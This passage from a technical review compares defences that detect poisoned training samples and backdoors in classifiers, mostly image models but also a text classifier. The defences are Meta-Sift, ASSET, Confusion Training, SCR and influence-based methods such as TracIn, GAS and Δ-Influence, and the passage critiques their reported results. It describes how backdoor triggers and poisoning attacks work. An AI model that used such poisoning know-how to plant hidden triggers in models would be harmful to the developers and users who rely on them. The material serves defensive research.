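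Poison in the base set is the most serious problem. In the same BadNets test, one poisoned image among the 1,000 lowered the TPR from 99.5% to 85.4%, five lowered it to 78.7%, and ten lowered it to 0.16%. Cancellation alone shouldn't cause such a collapse. With ten poisoned images, the base set is 1% poison and the suspect set is 5%, so the descent step should cancel only about a fifth of the ascent step's effect on the poison. Perhaps the detector learns the trigger from those few examples and then gives a flat output to every image that has it.

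### Finding clean samples in a poisoned dataset

Some defenders have no trusted data, for example because all their data comes from the web. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) examines whether they can select a clean base set from the poisoned dataset. This is easier than finding all the poison, since 1,000 clean images out of 50,000 are enough, but the selection must contain almost no poison. In the paper's tests, one poisoned image in a base set of 100 reduced the share of poison that another detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%.

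Checking images by eye isn't good enough. Zeng and colleagues gave 48 people from three data-labelling companies sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. The checkers missed about 11% of the images poisoned by dirty-label backdoors. They missed over 86% of those poisoned by clean-label attacks, hardly better than marking 10% of the images at random. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

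Existing scores for suspicious samples did badly too. In several tests, reversing ABL's selection rule by picking the images with the highest early loss gave a set with more poison than a random selection.

Meta-Sift, their own method, uses the idea that a model trained on clean data should have a high loss on poisoned data. It looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each sample $z_i$ a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves two linked problems:

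$$\max_{\psi}\; \sum_i (1 - v_i)\, L(\theta^*, z_i), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i v_i\, L(\theta, z_i)$$

Samples with weights near 1 belong to the training part, and those with weights near 0 belong to the test part. A small network with parameters $\psi$ computes each weight from the sample's loss, which is much faster than adjusting tens of thousands of weights separately.

Training takes only two passes through the data. In the first, every sample has a weight of 1. In the second, for each batch, Meta-Sift makes a trial update of the classifier, adjusts the weight network based on the resulting losses, and then makes the actual update with the new weights. The short training leaves most weights high, which suits the assumption that most of the data is clean.

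Meta-Sift trains five such pairs of networks, each on a copy of the dataset with randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred images. It averages the five weights for each sample and takes the highest-weighted samples from every class. In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, using five pairs instead of one raised the number of images it could select without including any poison from 1,550 to 5,170.

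Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images at a time from CIFAR-10 under twelve attacks, and none of the selections contained any poison, even when 40% of the data or of the target class was poisoned. The method also gave clean selections from traffic signs, faces and subsets of ImageNet. It took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10, but it needs a lot of memory. It failed when half the data or half the target class was poisoned. Its selections then contained between a quarter and two-thirds as much poison as random ones.

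Very rare poison is an easier test for a method like Meta-Sift. If 25 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a random selection of 1,000 contains no poison about 60% of the time. At a poison ratio of 5%, the same selection would contain about 50 poisoned images, far more than ASSET can tolerate, so Meta-Sift is most useful there.

Neither paper tests Meta-Sift and ASSET together. Zeng and colleagues showed that Meta-Sift's selections work about as well as trusted data in several other defences, but ASSET needs a base set that represents all the clean data. Meta-Sift chooses images whose weights stay high after cropping and blurring, which are likely to be typical, easy examples. Unusual clean images would then have few counterparts in the base set, and ASSET might flag more of them. Meta-Sift also needs labels because it selects within each class, so it can't supply a base set for the unlabelled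 data that Pan and colleagues designed ASSET to handle.

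## How well does ASSET detect poisoned samples in tests?

With a clean, well-matched base set, ASSET found at least 84% of the poisoned samples in every test its developers published, except those where the attacker targeted ASSET itself. It usually found well over 90%, with few false alarms. A rival team later ran it on a partial backdoor and on a clean dataset, and it wrongly flagged more than a third of the clean images both times.

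Pan and colleagues tested 56 attack settings across three ways of training: from scratch on labelled data, by pre-training on unlabelled data, and by fine-tuning an existing model. They compared ASSET with seven detectors. Four were Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, ABL and Confusion Training (CT). The other three were SPECTRE, which uses trusted samples to refine the Spectral Signatures score; Beatrix, which looks for unusual higher-order statistics in a network's activations; and STRIP, which checks whether predictions stay confident when an image is disturbed. Every method that can use a base set got the same 1,000 images.

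### Training from scratch

The main test used CIFAR-10 and seven attacks, each at the poison ratio from its original paper. CT was the strongest rival. The ASR in this table is for a model retrained on the data that each detector left in:

| Attack | Poison ratio | ASSET TPR | ASSET FPR | ASSET ASR | CT TPR | CT FPR | CT ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 99.5% | 0.55% | 2.7% | 99.0% | 3.72% | 3.4% |
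| Blend | 5% | 100% | 0.00% | 0.4% | 98.1% | 4.53% | 31.3% |
| WaNet | 10% | 90.7% | 8.09% | 1.9% | 95.8% | 2.64% | 0.5% |
| ISSBA | 1% | 95.6% | 0.36% | 1.6% | 96.6% | 4.37% | 1.1% |
| LC (clean-label) | 1% | 96.2% | 0.75% | 1.2% | 100% | 9.01% | 0.4% |
| SAA (clean-label) | 1% | 96.6% | 0.39% | 1.1% | 95.2% | 5.44% | 2.2% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.05% | 92.0% | 0.34% | 9.7% | 0% | 5.54% | 100% |
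| Average | | 95.8% | 1.49% | 2.7% | 83.5% | 5.03% | 19.9% |

ASSET's lead in average TPR comes entirely from the Narcissus attack. Over the other six attacks, CT caught slightly more of the poisoned samples, about 97% against 96%, but ASSET had fewer false alarms, with an average FPR of 1.7% against 5.0%. Models trained on data filtered with ASSET averaged 94.6% clean accuracy, slightly above the 94.1% of models trained on the unfiltered data.

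Against the Narcissus attack, ASSET found 23 of the 25 poisoned images, Beatrix found three, and the other six detectors found none. Filtering with ASSET cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 9.7%. Pan and colleagues count this as a success because random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

That standard is generous because a model with 95% accuracy whose mistakes are spread evenly would misclassify only about 0.6% of images from other classes as the attacker's target class. Either the two remaining poisoned images still had some effect, or the trigger is so similar to the target class that even a clean model misclassifies images containing it. Retraining without any of the 25 images would show which, but the paper doesn't report that test.

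ASSET did worst on WaNet, where it missed about 465 of 5,000 poisoned images and discarded about 3,600 clean ones. But the retrained model's ASR was only 1.9%. This fits a finding by Gao and colleagues, who couldn't get a high ASR from WaNet with 500 poisoned images, a poison ratio of 1%.

### From 25 poisoned images to 25,000

Pan and colleagues also varied the poison ratio from 0.05% to 50% for two attacks and counted the poisoned images that each detector missed:

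| Attack | Poisoned images | Missed by ASSET | Missed by CT | Missed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| BadNets | 500 | 17 | 0 | 23 |
| BadNets | 2,500 | 13 | 20 | 109 |
| BadNets | 10,000 | 7 | 16 | 170 |
| BadNets | 25,000 | 4 | 25,000 | 158 |
| Blend | 25 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| Blend | 500 | 2 | 16 | 44 |
| Blend | 2,500 | 0 | 33 | 5 |
| Blend | 10,000 | 13 | 3,659 | 27 |
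| Blend | 25,000 | 8 | 25,000 | 1,023 |

ASSET never missed more than 17 poisoned images. CT did about as well at the two lowest poisoning ratios but found no poisoned images when half the data was poisoned. Pan and colleagues suggest that CT failed there because its fixed settings suit small amounts of poison. The result at 50% is weak evidence about realistic attacks, since an attacker who can succeed with 25 images has no reason to contribute half the dataset.

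The ASSET paper treats a defence as failed if more than 30 poisoned images remain, because in its authors' experience that many can still give an attack success rate above 30%. No detector can fail by this rule at the lowest poison ratio, where there are only 25 poisoned images. SPECTRE, for example, would pass even though it missed all 25 with the Blend attack.

The count also leaves out false alarms. In the Narcissus test, ASSET flagged about 170 clean images along with the 23 poisoned ones.

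In another test, the researchers planted four backdoors at once, poisoning 21% of CIFAR-10 in total. ASSET had an average TPR of 95.2% and an FPR of 0.36%, close to CT's 93.7% and 1.22%. Each of the other six detectors missed more than half of the poison from at least one attack. In a single test on text, with 10% of the SST-2 film-review sentences poisoned, ASSET had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 3.8%.

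### Unlabelled data

In self-supervised learning, a network first learns a representation from images without labels. SimCLR, for instance, trains the network to represent two altered copies of one image similarly and different images differently. The developer then trains a final layer on a small labelled dataset. In these tests, the attacker could poison only the unlabelled images.

With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, ASSET had an average TPR of 95.0% and an FPR of 0.54% over three attacks. The next-best method, Beatrix, had an average TPR of 25.7%.

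ASSET's large lead is over detectors meant for labelled data, which Pan and colleagues had to adapt. They left out CT and STRIP, which can't work without labels. Activation Clustering and Beatrix normally examine one class at a time, but here they had to treat the whole dataset as one group. If there are ten classes and all the poison is in one, its share of the whole dataset is a tenth of its share of that class, so it's harder to see as a separate cluster.

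Two of the three attacks also barely worked. Without a defence, they succeeded on 404 and 435 test images, an ASR of under 10%, and Beatrix found less than 3% of their poisoned samples. Pan and colleagues point out that a model which hardly reacts to a trigger gives a detector little to go on. That makes ASSET's TPR of 91.5% and 96.0% on these attacks more impressive, but finding such poison is less urgent. (The results tables give the poison ratio of these two attacks as 0.5%. The description of the set-up, in which half of one class is poisoned, implies 5% for CIFAR-10.)

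The third attack, CTRL, is effective, with an ASR of 81.4% at a poison ratio of 1%. ASSET found 97.4% of its poisoned samples and Beatrix found 73.4%. Retraining on the remaining data gave an ASR of 2.5% after ASSET and 16.8% after Beatrix, so the gap between the two methods is much smaller on this effective attack than on average.

Pan and colleagues repeated the test with three other pre-training methods and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which added 21 combinations of attack, method and dataset. ASSET's TPR was between 88.6% and 98.8%, and its FPR never exceeded 0.73%. They give no results for any other detector in these 21 cases, so the tests show that ASSET works across pre-training methods but not how much better it is than other detectors.

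### Fine-tuning a pre-trained model

Many developers take a model that someone else has trained and adapt it to a small dataset of their own. In this setting, the small dataset contains the poison. Pan and colleagues tested two attacks in which the developer fine-tunes the whole network and two in which the developer trains only the last layer.

On CIFAR-10, ASSET had an average true positive rate (TPR) of 97.2% and a false positive rate of 0.50%. The next best method in the results table was SPECTRE, with a TPR of 70.4%, so ASSET led by 26.8 percentage points. The paper's abstract claims a lead of 33.2 points over the best existing method, which the table doesn't support. That figure is closer to ASSET's lead over CT, which averaged 63.8%.

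CT's average is low mainly because it found none of the Blend samples when only the last layer was trained. It found between 78% and 95% of the poison from the other three attacks. On STL-10, CT found 98.7% of the Blend samples and averaged 94.0%, while ASSET averaged 96.8%. ASSET's lead over the best rival therefore shrinks from 27 points to 3 when the dataset and network change. ASSET still had a much lower false positive rate on STL-10, at 0.31% against CT's 5.91%.

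The other detectors mostly did worse in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. Pan and colleagues visualized the learned representations and found that clean and poisoned samples overlap more in a fine-tuned network. They attribute this to how much the network had already learned about images before it was trained on poisoned data.

The backdoor was also harder to remove completely. ASSET caught 99.2% of the Blend samples on CIFAR-10, but the retrained model still had an ASR of 16.2%. Ordinary mistakes explain only part of this. The model misclassified about 25% of clean images, so if its errors were evenly spread, it would put roughly 3% of the images from other classes into the attacker's class.

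### A partial backdoor and a clean dataset

All the results so far come from ASSET's developers. In the 2025 paper on Telltale, their detector based on loss trajectories, Gao and colleagues ran ASSET and CT on three CIFAR-10 datasets:

| Dataset | ASSET TPR | ASSET FPR | CT TPR | CT FPR | Telltale TPR | Telltale FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% poisoned | 90.72% | 1.46% | 12.00% | 8.31% | 95.52% | 0.61% |
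| Partial backdoor, 2% poisoned | 73.38% | 37.52% | 96.80% | 2.35% | 97.55% | 0.45% |
| No poison | – | 37.02% | – | 6.59% | – | 1.24% |

The Narcissus result confirms what Pan and colleagues found, both for ASSET and for CT. It also makes a faulty installation of ASSET a less likely explanation for the other two results. (With 25 poisoned images, each image is worth four percentage points, so a TPR of 90.72% can't come from a single run. It may be an average, but the paper doesn't give a number of runs.)

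On the partial backdoor, ASSET missed about 266 of 1,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 18,400 of 49,000 clean ones. The dataset also contained 2,000 cover samples. Even if ASSET flagged all of them, they would account for only about a ninth of the false alarms. Gao and colleagues got similar results with half as many cover samples.

ASSET's result on the clean dataset is the more serious problem, since most datasets are probably clean. It flagged 37.02% of the 50,000 images, so a defender who trusted it would discard 18,510 good images, compared with about 3,300 for CT. Gao and colleagues warn that a company might also accuse an honest contributor of an attack.

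They did not retrain a model on the remaining data. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, when Activation Clustering had slightly higher false positive rates, the retrained models had a clean accuracy of 77% to 83%. The loss of accuracy depends on which images a detector removes, so ASSET could cause a smaller or larger loss.

Gao and colleagues say that ASSET assumes the data is poisoned, but they don't explain how this leads to false alarms, and they give no cause for the failure on partial backdoors. In both failed tests, the FPR is close to the 37.3% that Pan and colleagues measured at a 5% poison ratio without the inner loop. This suggests but doesn't prove that the inner loop wasn't concentrating poison in either case. The clean dataset contained no poison to concentrate. With a partial backdoor, the model has to use the image's content as well as the trigger, so its logits, which are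 the inner loop's only input, may differ less between poisoned and ordinary images.

A defender could check this by counting how many poisoned images the inner loop selects in each case. If the inference is right, better features for the inner loop might help with partial backdoors, but for a clean dataset the defender would need a separate test to decide whether to filter at all.

Gao and colleagues were presenting a competing detector, so they had an interest in the outcome. They don't say how large a base set they gave ASSET or whether they adjusted its settings. Still, Pan and colleagues report no test on a clean dataset or on a backdoor they describe as partial, so their results don't contradict these findings.

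### Later comparisons without ASSET

Such gaps are common. In a November 2025 review of how backdoor defences are evaluated, Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss what a defence does when there is no attack. They recommend that researchers always report it.

Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments, which took more than 170 days of computing time. They covered five attacks, four network designs and three datasets, at poison ratios from zero to 20%. The defences didn't include ASSET or CT, so the experiments don't directly test either, but they do show that results from one setting can carry over badly to another. On CIFAR-100, the defences that brought the ASR of attacks such as Narcissus close to zero did so by cutting clean accuracy to below 10%. On the full ImageNet, only Meta-Sift kept both a low ASR and a useful accuracy. Every defence was run with its default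 settings, which is fair but probably underrates some of them.

Across ten runs of the same BadNets test, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Pan and colleagues give one figure per test with no measure of spread, so small differences between ASSET and CT in their tables may mean little.

The newest comparison is the one by Yang and colleagues, from November 2026, which introduces Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR). Like Spectral Signatures, SCR searches the representations of a model trained on the suspect data. For each image with representation $h_i$, it finds the mixture of trusted images $h^r_j$ from the same class that comes closest:

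$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\Big\|h_i - \sum_j \alpha_j h^r_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|^2, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

The residual, $r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha^*_j h^r_j$, is the part of $h_i$ that the mixture can't account for. A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, since an unusual clean image can have one too, so SCR looks for a group of images in one class whose residuals point in the same direction. It estimates this shared shift for every class and examines a class further only if its shift is far larger than is typical of the others. Within a suspect class, it flags the images whose residuals extend unusually far in the shared direction, using a cut-off based on the trusted images.

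Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight detectors, including CT, and averaged ten runs for each test:

| Dataset | Attacks | SCR TPR | SCR FPR | CT TPR | CT FPR | Best rival's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.71% | 1.96% | 80.27% | 2.84% | 85.95% (SPECTRE) |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.87% | 0.43% | 61.95% | 1.31% | 68.82% (SAM-Beatrix) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.81% | 0.23% | 87.00% | 1.23% | 87.00% (CT) |

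CT found no poisoned samples in six of the 30 tests and at least 77% of them in each of the other 24. It caught 96.8% of the WaNet samples on CIFAR-10 and 99.6% on Tiny ImageNet, but none on CIFAR-100. A detector that ranked samples badly would usually find at least a few poisoned ones, so the cause may again be CT's check for suspicious classes. CT also had less trusted data than in its developers' main tests, with 300 images on CIFAR-10 instead of 2,000.

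SCR did well in the two situations where ASSET failed. It found at least 99.8% of the samples from TaCT, a partial backdoor, on all three datasets, and it flagged nothing in the clean versions of those datasets. The check on classes prevents the false alarms. Without it, the average false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%.

SCR's FPR against TaCT on CIFAR-10 was 5.94%, or about 2,900 clean images. If these all came from the attacked class, as they should by design, SCR discarded more than half of that class's 5,000 clean images. Averaged over the attacks, accuracy on the attacked class after retraining was 93.0% with SCR, modestly below the 95.3% reached when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned samples.

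These results don't establish that SCR is better than ASSET, because Yang and colleagues did not run ASSET or Telltale, and Narcissus is not among their attacks. SCR also needs labels, including 30 trusted, labelled images per class, so it can't replace ASSET for unlabelled pre-training data. It relies on the attacker targeting a single class, which then stands out from the rest. Several backdoors aimed at different classes could make a large shift look normal, whereas ASSET handled four backdoors at once.

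## Can influence estimates identify poisoned samples?

Influence estimates can identify most of the poisoned samples once the defender has seen the backdoor cause a wrong prediction and can trace that prediction back to the training data. The simplest estimates do this poorly, and the methods that do it well either correct those estimates or work with groups of samples instead. A defender who has not seen such a failure can only measure how strongly training samples affect one another, which is slower and has worked less well.

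### Leaving out one sample

The influence of a training sample $z_i$ on a test input $z_{\text{te}}$ is the rise in the loss on $z_{\text{te}}$ when the defender leaves $z_i$ out and retrains:

$$I(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{te}};\, \theta_{-i}) - \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{te}};\, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ are the parameters after training on all the data and $\theta_{-i}$ those after training without $z_i$. The test input is labelled with the model's prediction, even if this is wrong. If the model classifies a plane with the grey pixel as a bird, the loss measures how far the model's output is from "bird". A poisoned sample that helped cause this mistake has a positive influence, because without it the model would give "bird" a lower probability.

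Measuring each sample's influence directly takes one training run per sample. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that training one CIFAR-10 model took 108.5 seconds, so training 50,000 models, one for each training image, would take about 63 days.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from classical statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the same quantity from a single trained model:

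$$I(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_{\text{te}};\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta)$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta)$, is the gradient of the training sample's loss and determines the direction in which the sample pulls the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives the parameter movement, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. Multiplying by the gradient for the test input then gives the change in test loss, and $1/n$ is the weight of one sample among $n$.

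The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for a deep network. The Hessian of a network with 11 million parameters has about 120 trillion entries, so researchers approximate its inverse, and even that can be slow. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) gave up on the calculation for an ImageNet model after 15 days on four graphics cards.

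TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian by following training itself. Whenever gradient descent uses a training sample, TracIn credits the sample with the resulting fall in the test loss. The usual version saves the model at a set $\mathcal{T}$ of checkpoints and estimates what every sample would have contributed at each of them:

$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \big\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta_t),\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_{\text{te}};\theta_t) \big\rangle$$

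The learning rate $\eta_t$ is the size of a training step, and $b$ is the number of samples in a batch. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is positive when a step that lowers the loss on the training sample also lowers it on the test input. With ten checkpoints, scoring CIFAR-10 requires 500,000 training gradients, though a defender can use the same gradients for many test inputs at once.

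### Searching before any failure

A defender who has not seen a triggered input has no $z_{\text{te}}$ to put into these formulas. In *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) use the other training samples instead. They assume that poisoned samples affect one another more than clean ones do, because they all train the model on the same link between trigger and label. Removing one bird photograph should hardly change the prediction for another, while removing one plane with the grey pixel should slightly lower the model's confidence in its predictions for the other planes that have it.

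The method trains a model on the suspect data and uses influence functions to estimate the effect of every training sample on every other. It averages the two directions for each pair, which gives a graph with samples as nodes and influences as the weights of the edges. It then looks for the group $V$ with the highest average weight:

$$\max_{V}\; \frac{1}{|E_V|} \sum_{(i,j) \in E_V} \frac{I(z_i, z_j) + I(z_j, z_i)}{2} \qquad \text{subject to } |V| = \varepsilon N$$

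$E_V$ is the set of edges inside the group, $N$ is the number of training samples, and $\varepsilon$ is the poison ratio. Without the size condition, the best group would always be the strongest pair, since adding a third sample can only lower the average. The defender therefore has to supply the number of poisoned samples, as with Spectral Signatures, or tune it on separate data.

Finding the best group exactly is infeasible for a large dataset, so Sun and colleagues use two approximate searches. The greedy one starts from the strongest pair and adds one sample at a time. The agglomerative one starts with every sample on its own and keeps merging the two groups whose union has the highest average. They then remove 1.5 times as many samples as are poisoned and retrain. This was the ASR on CIFAR-10 at a poison ratio of 5%, with the agglomerative search:

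| Attack | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | Influence graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 93.4% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Semantic | 93.4% | 87.6% | 85.6% | 41.1% |
| Input-aware (trigger differs by image) | 93.4% | 91.4% | 90.5% | 57.2% |
| Mixing | 93.4% | 87.8% | 85.4% | 34.7% |

The influence graph is clearly better than the older detectors on the three harder attacks, but all three backdoors still worked on more than a third of triggered images. It did better on text. With 10% of the SST-2 film-review sentences poisoned, the attack success rate after cleaning with the influence graph was 4.5% to 16.7% across five attacks, compared with 24.9% to 90.8% for Spectral Signatures.

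These numbers warrant some caution. Four different attacks have exactly the same ASR without a defence, which is odd. One set of results for varying poison ratios, labelled SST-2, matches the main results for AG News at the ratio they share. The tables also omit the TPR, the FPR and clean accuracy, so we don't know how many clean samples the method removes. At a poison ratio of 5%, it removes 3,750 CIFAR-10 images, of which at least 1,250 must be clean.

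The method is also very slow on large datasets. CIFAR-10 has about 1.25 billion pairs of training images, and the search takes on the order of $\varepsilon N^3$ steps, or about six trillion at a 5% poison ratio. Sun and colleagues call this the main limitation.

### Why the poison doesn't top the list

After a triggered failure, the defender has a test input and needs only one set of influence scores. Even then, plain influence functions often don't rank the poisoned samples highest. When Shan and colleagues used them to trace a BadNets failure on CIFAR-10, precision and true positive rate were both below 69%.

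Lin and colleagues got a much worse result with only 20 poisoned images in all of CIFAR-10. Only two of them were among the 190 images with the highest influence scores, which is far more than expected by chance but useless for cleaning the data.

Approximation error explains only part of the failure. Lin and colleagues also measured the true effect of leaving out single images by training 39 models, each without one image. They tested the ten images with the highest scores, the ten with the lowest, and all the remaining poisoned images. For many of the poisoned images, the effect was nearly as small as for clean ones, so even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out influence would have missed them.

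Estimating influence by removing one sample at a time can miss poisoned samples because they are redundant. Suppose an attack needs any 20 poisoned images to work and the dataset contains 50. If the defender removes any one of them, 49 remain and the backdoor works as before, so each image has an influence of zero even though together they cause the backdoor. In a test with 50 poisoned images, Lin and colleagues could remove up to half the training data at random without changing the model's confidence in the wrong label.

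Influence scores are also unstable. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small networks several times on the same data, changing only the random starting parameters, and compared the scores from each pair of runs. For handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, the correlation was 0.04 for leave-one-out retraining and 0.02 for influence functions, so a sample's score in one run barely predicted its score in another. They computed the inverse Hessian exactly, apart from a small correction that makes the inversion possible, so a crude approximation can't explain the low correlation for influence functions. TracIn was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.78.

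One suggestion is to average the scores over many models trained with different starting parameters and data orders. The correlation between average TracIn scores from two separate sets of 20 models rose to 0.94. The correlation for leave-one-out retraining rose to only 0.60 on the digits and stayed near zero on a second dataset, of handwritten letters. Influence functions had correlations near zero on both datasets, even after averaging.

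K and Søgaard then planted a backdoor in each dataset and checked whether the poisoned samples had a higher average influence on triggered inputs than the clean ones. After averaging over 20 models, every estimator passed on the digits, but only TracIn and Grad-Cos passed on the letters. Grad-Cos is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training sample and the test input. (The paper's introduction lists Grad-Cos as a failure on this dataset, but the results section lists it as a success.) This test is quite easy, because 10% of the digits were poisoned and the comparison uses group averages. An estimator can pass it and still rank many individual poisoned samples below clean ones.

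### Low loss, low score

Grad-Cos may do well because it ignores the length of the gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, argue that length misleads the other estimators. A sample that the model fits well has a low loss and hence a short gradient. In a two-class model with a single output, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that output has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the sample's label. This is 0.001 for a sample with $p = 0.999$ and 0.6 for one with $p = 0.4$, so the second sample gets 600 times the weight, regardless of whether either is related to the test input.

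Poisoned samples often have a very low loss, which ABL uses to find them. Their low loss also moves them down a ranking by influence, an effect Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty.

In a deliberately easy test, networks had to tell frogs from planes in 10,000 photographs, and researchers added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "plane" to the training data. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always answered "plane", so the 150 images caused this behaviour. Yet none of the four standard estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential images, and influence functions gave the highest scores to frogs. During most of training, the loss on the zeros was several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs.

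Their remedy, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn, this gives a score they call GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \frac{\big\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta_t),\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_{\text{te}};\theta_t) \big\rangle}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta_t)\|\;\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_{\text{te}};\theta_t)\|}$$

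The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, so GAS is Grad-Cos added up over the course of training.

A model with two parameters can show the effect. Let the test gradient be $(1, 0)$. A well-learned poisoned sample has the gradient $(0.2, 0)$, which is short but points in the same direction. A hard clean sample has the gradient $(2, 2)$, which is long and points 45 degrees away.

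| Sample | Gradient | Dot product | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, well learned | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Clean, hard | (2, 2) | 2 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

By the dot product, the clean sample is ten times as influential as the poisoned one. By cosine similarity, the poisoned sample comes first.

A few layers can still dominate the result. In one experiment, the first and last layers of a network had 0.04% of its parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the test gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also tried a layerwise version, GAS-L, which rescales each layer's gradient separately.

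To clean a dataset, they compute the scores for one failed input, remove the training samples with unusually high scores, retrain, and repeat until the model stops making the mistake. They tested this on two backdoors and on two attacks that need no trigger because they aim at a single test input:

| Attack | GAS TPR | GAS FPR | GAS-L TPR | GAS-L FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 98.1% | 0.17% |
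| Images, backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | 92.3% | 0.73% |
| Text, single input | 99.6% | 0.02% | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| Images, single input | 65.1% | 0.02% | 58.6% | 0.03% |

These false positive rates are very low. In the text test, 50 of about 67,000 sentences were poisoned, and GAS found nearly all of them while wrongly flagging about 13 clean ones.

The ASR on the failed input fell to zero in every case, but this isn't evidence of success because the procedure runs until that happens. The ASR on other triggered inputs is a fairer test. Starting from a single failure, GAS cut the overall ASR from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor. GAS-L reached 6.5% and 6.7%, respectively.

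The image backdoor was a two-class problem with 10,000 training images, which is easier than the full CIFAR-10. Results were also less favourable when Sun and colleagues tested an earlier cosine-similarity method by Hammoudeh and Lowd on their own CIFAR-10 attacks. It left an ASR of 5.4% for the pixel attack but between 75% and 85% for the other three. The influence graph did better on all four, even though it uses ordinary gradients from a finished model and so should be subject to the low-loss penalty. The earlier method differs from GAS, so these results don't show how GAS would do against those attacks.

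### Changing the failed input

Another way to correct the scores is to compare them before and after changing the test example. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind ABL) starts from a misclassified input, such as the plane with the grey pixel that the model calls a bird. The poisoned samples support this prediction. If the defender keeps the image but changes its label to "truck", the poisoned samples count against the new label, so their influence drops sharply. An ordinary photograph of a bird has less to do with the grey pixel, so its influence should change less.

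The method works as follows:

1. Compute the influence of every training sample on the failed input. Δ-Influence uses EK-FAC, a modern approximation of influence functions.
2. Make several altered copies of the input. Each has a random new label, and the image is blurred, rotated or changed in colour.
3. Compute the influence scores again for each copy $g_j(z_{\text{te}})$ and take the difference:
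$$\Delta_{ij} = I(z_i,\, g_j(z_{\text{te}})) - I(z_i,\, z_{\text{te}})$$
4. Flag a training sample if the difference is below a negative threshold for nearly all the copies.
5. Remove the flagged samples and retrain, or make the model unlearn them.

Some clean samples also drop sharply for one copy or another, but few do so for nearly all of them. (The paper's printed formula for influence has a minus sign that would make the scores of poisoned samples rise. The method makes sense with the sign used above.)

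Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each time starting from one failed input. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack on a single test input, and the other two are dirty-label backdoors:

| Dataset | Attack | Poisoned images | EK-FAC TPR | EK-FAC precision | Δ-Influence TPR | Δ-Influence precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Frequency trigger | 500 | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
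| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 500 | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Witches' Brew | 500 | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Frequency trigger | 125 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 350 | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Witches' Brew | 125 | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

After retraining, the ASR was below 5% in all six cases for Δ-Influence and in three for EK-FAC. Precision is still low: for BadNets on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence must have flagged about 2,800 images to find 496 poisoned ones, an FPR of nearly 5%. This is acceptable for repairing a model, since clean accuracy hardly suffered, but it would be a poor basis for accusing whoever supplied the flagged images. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with GAS.

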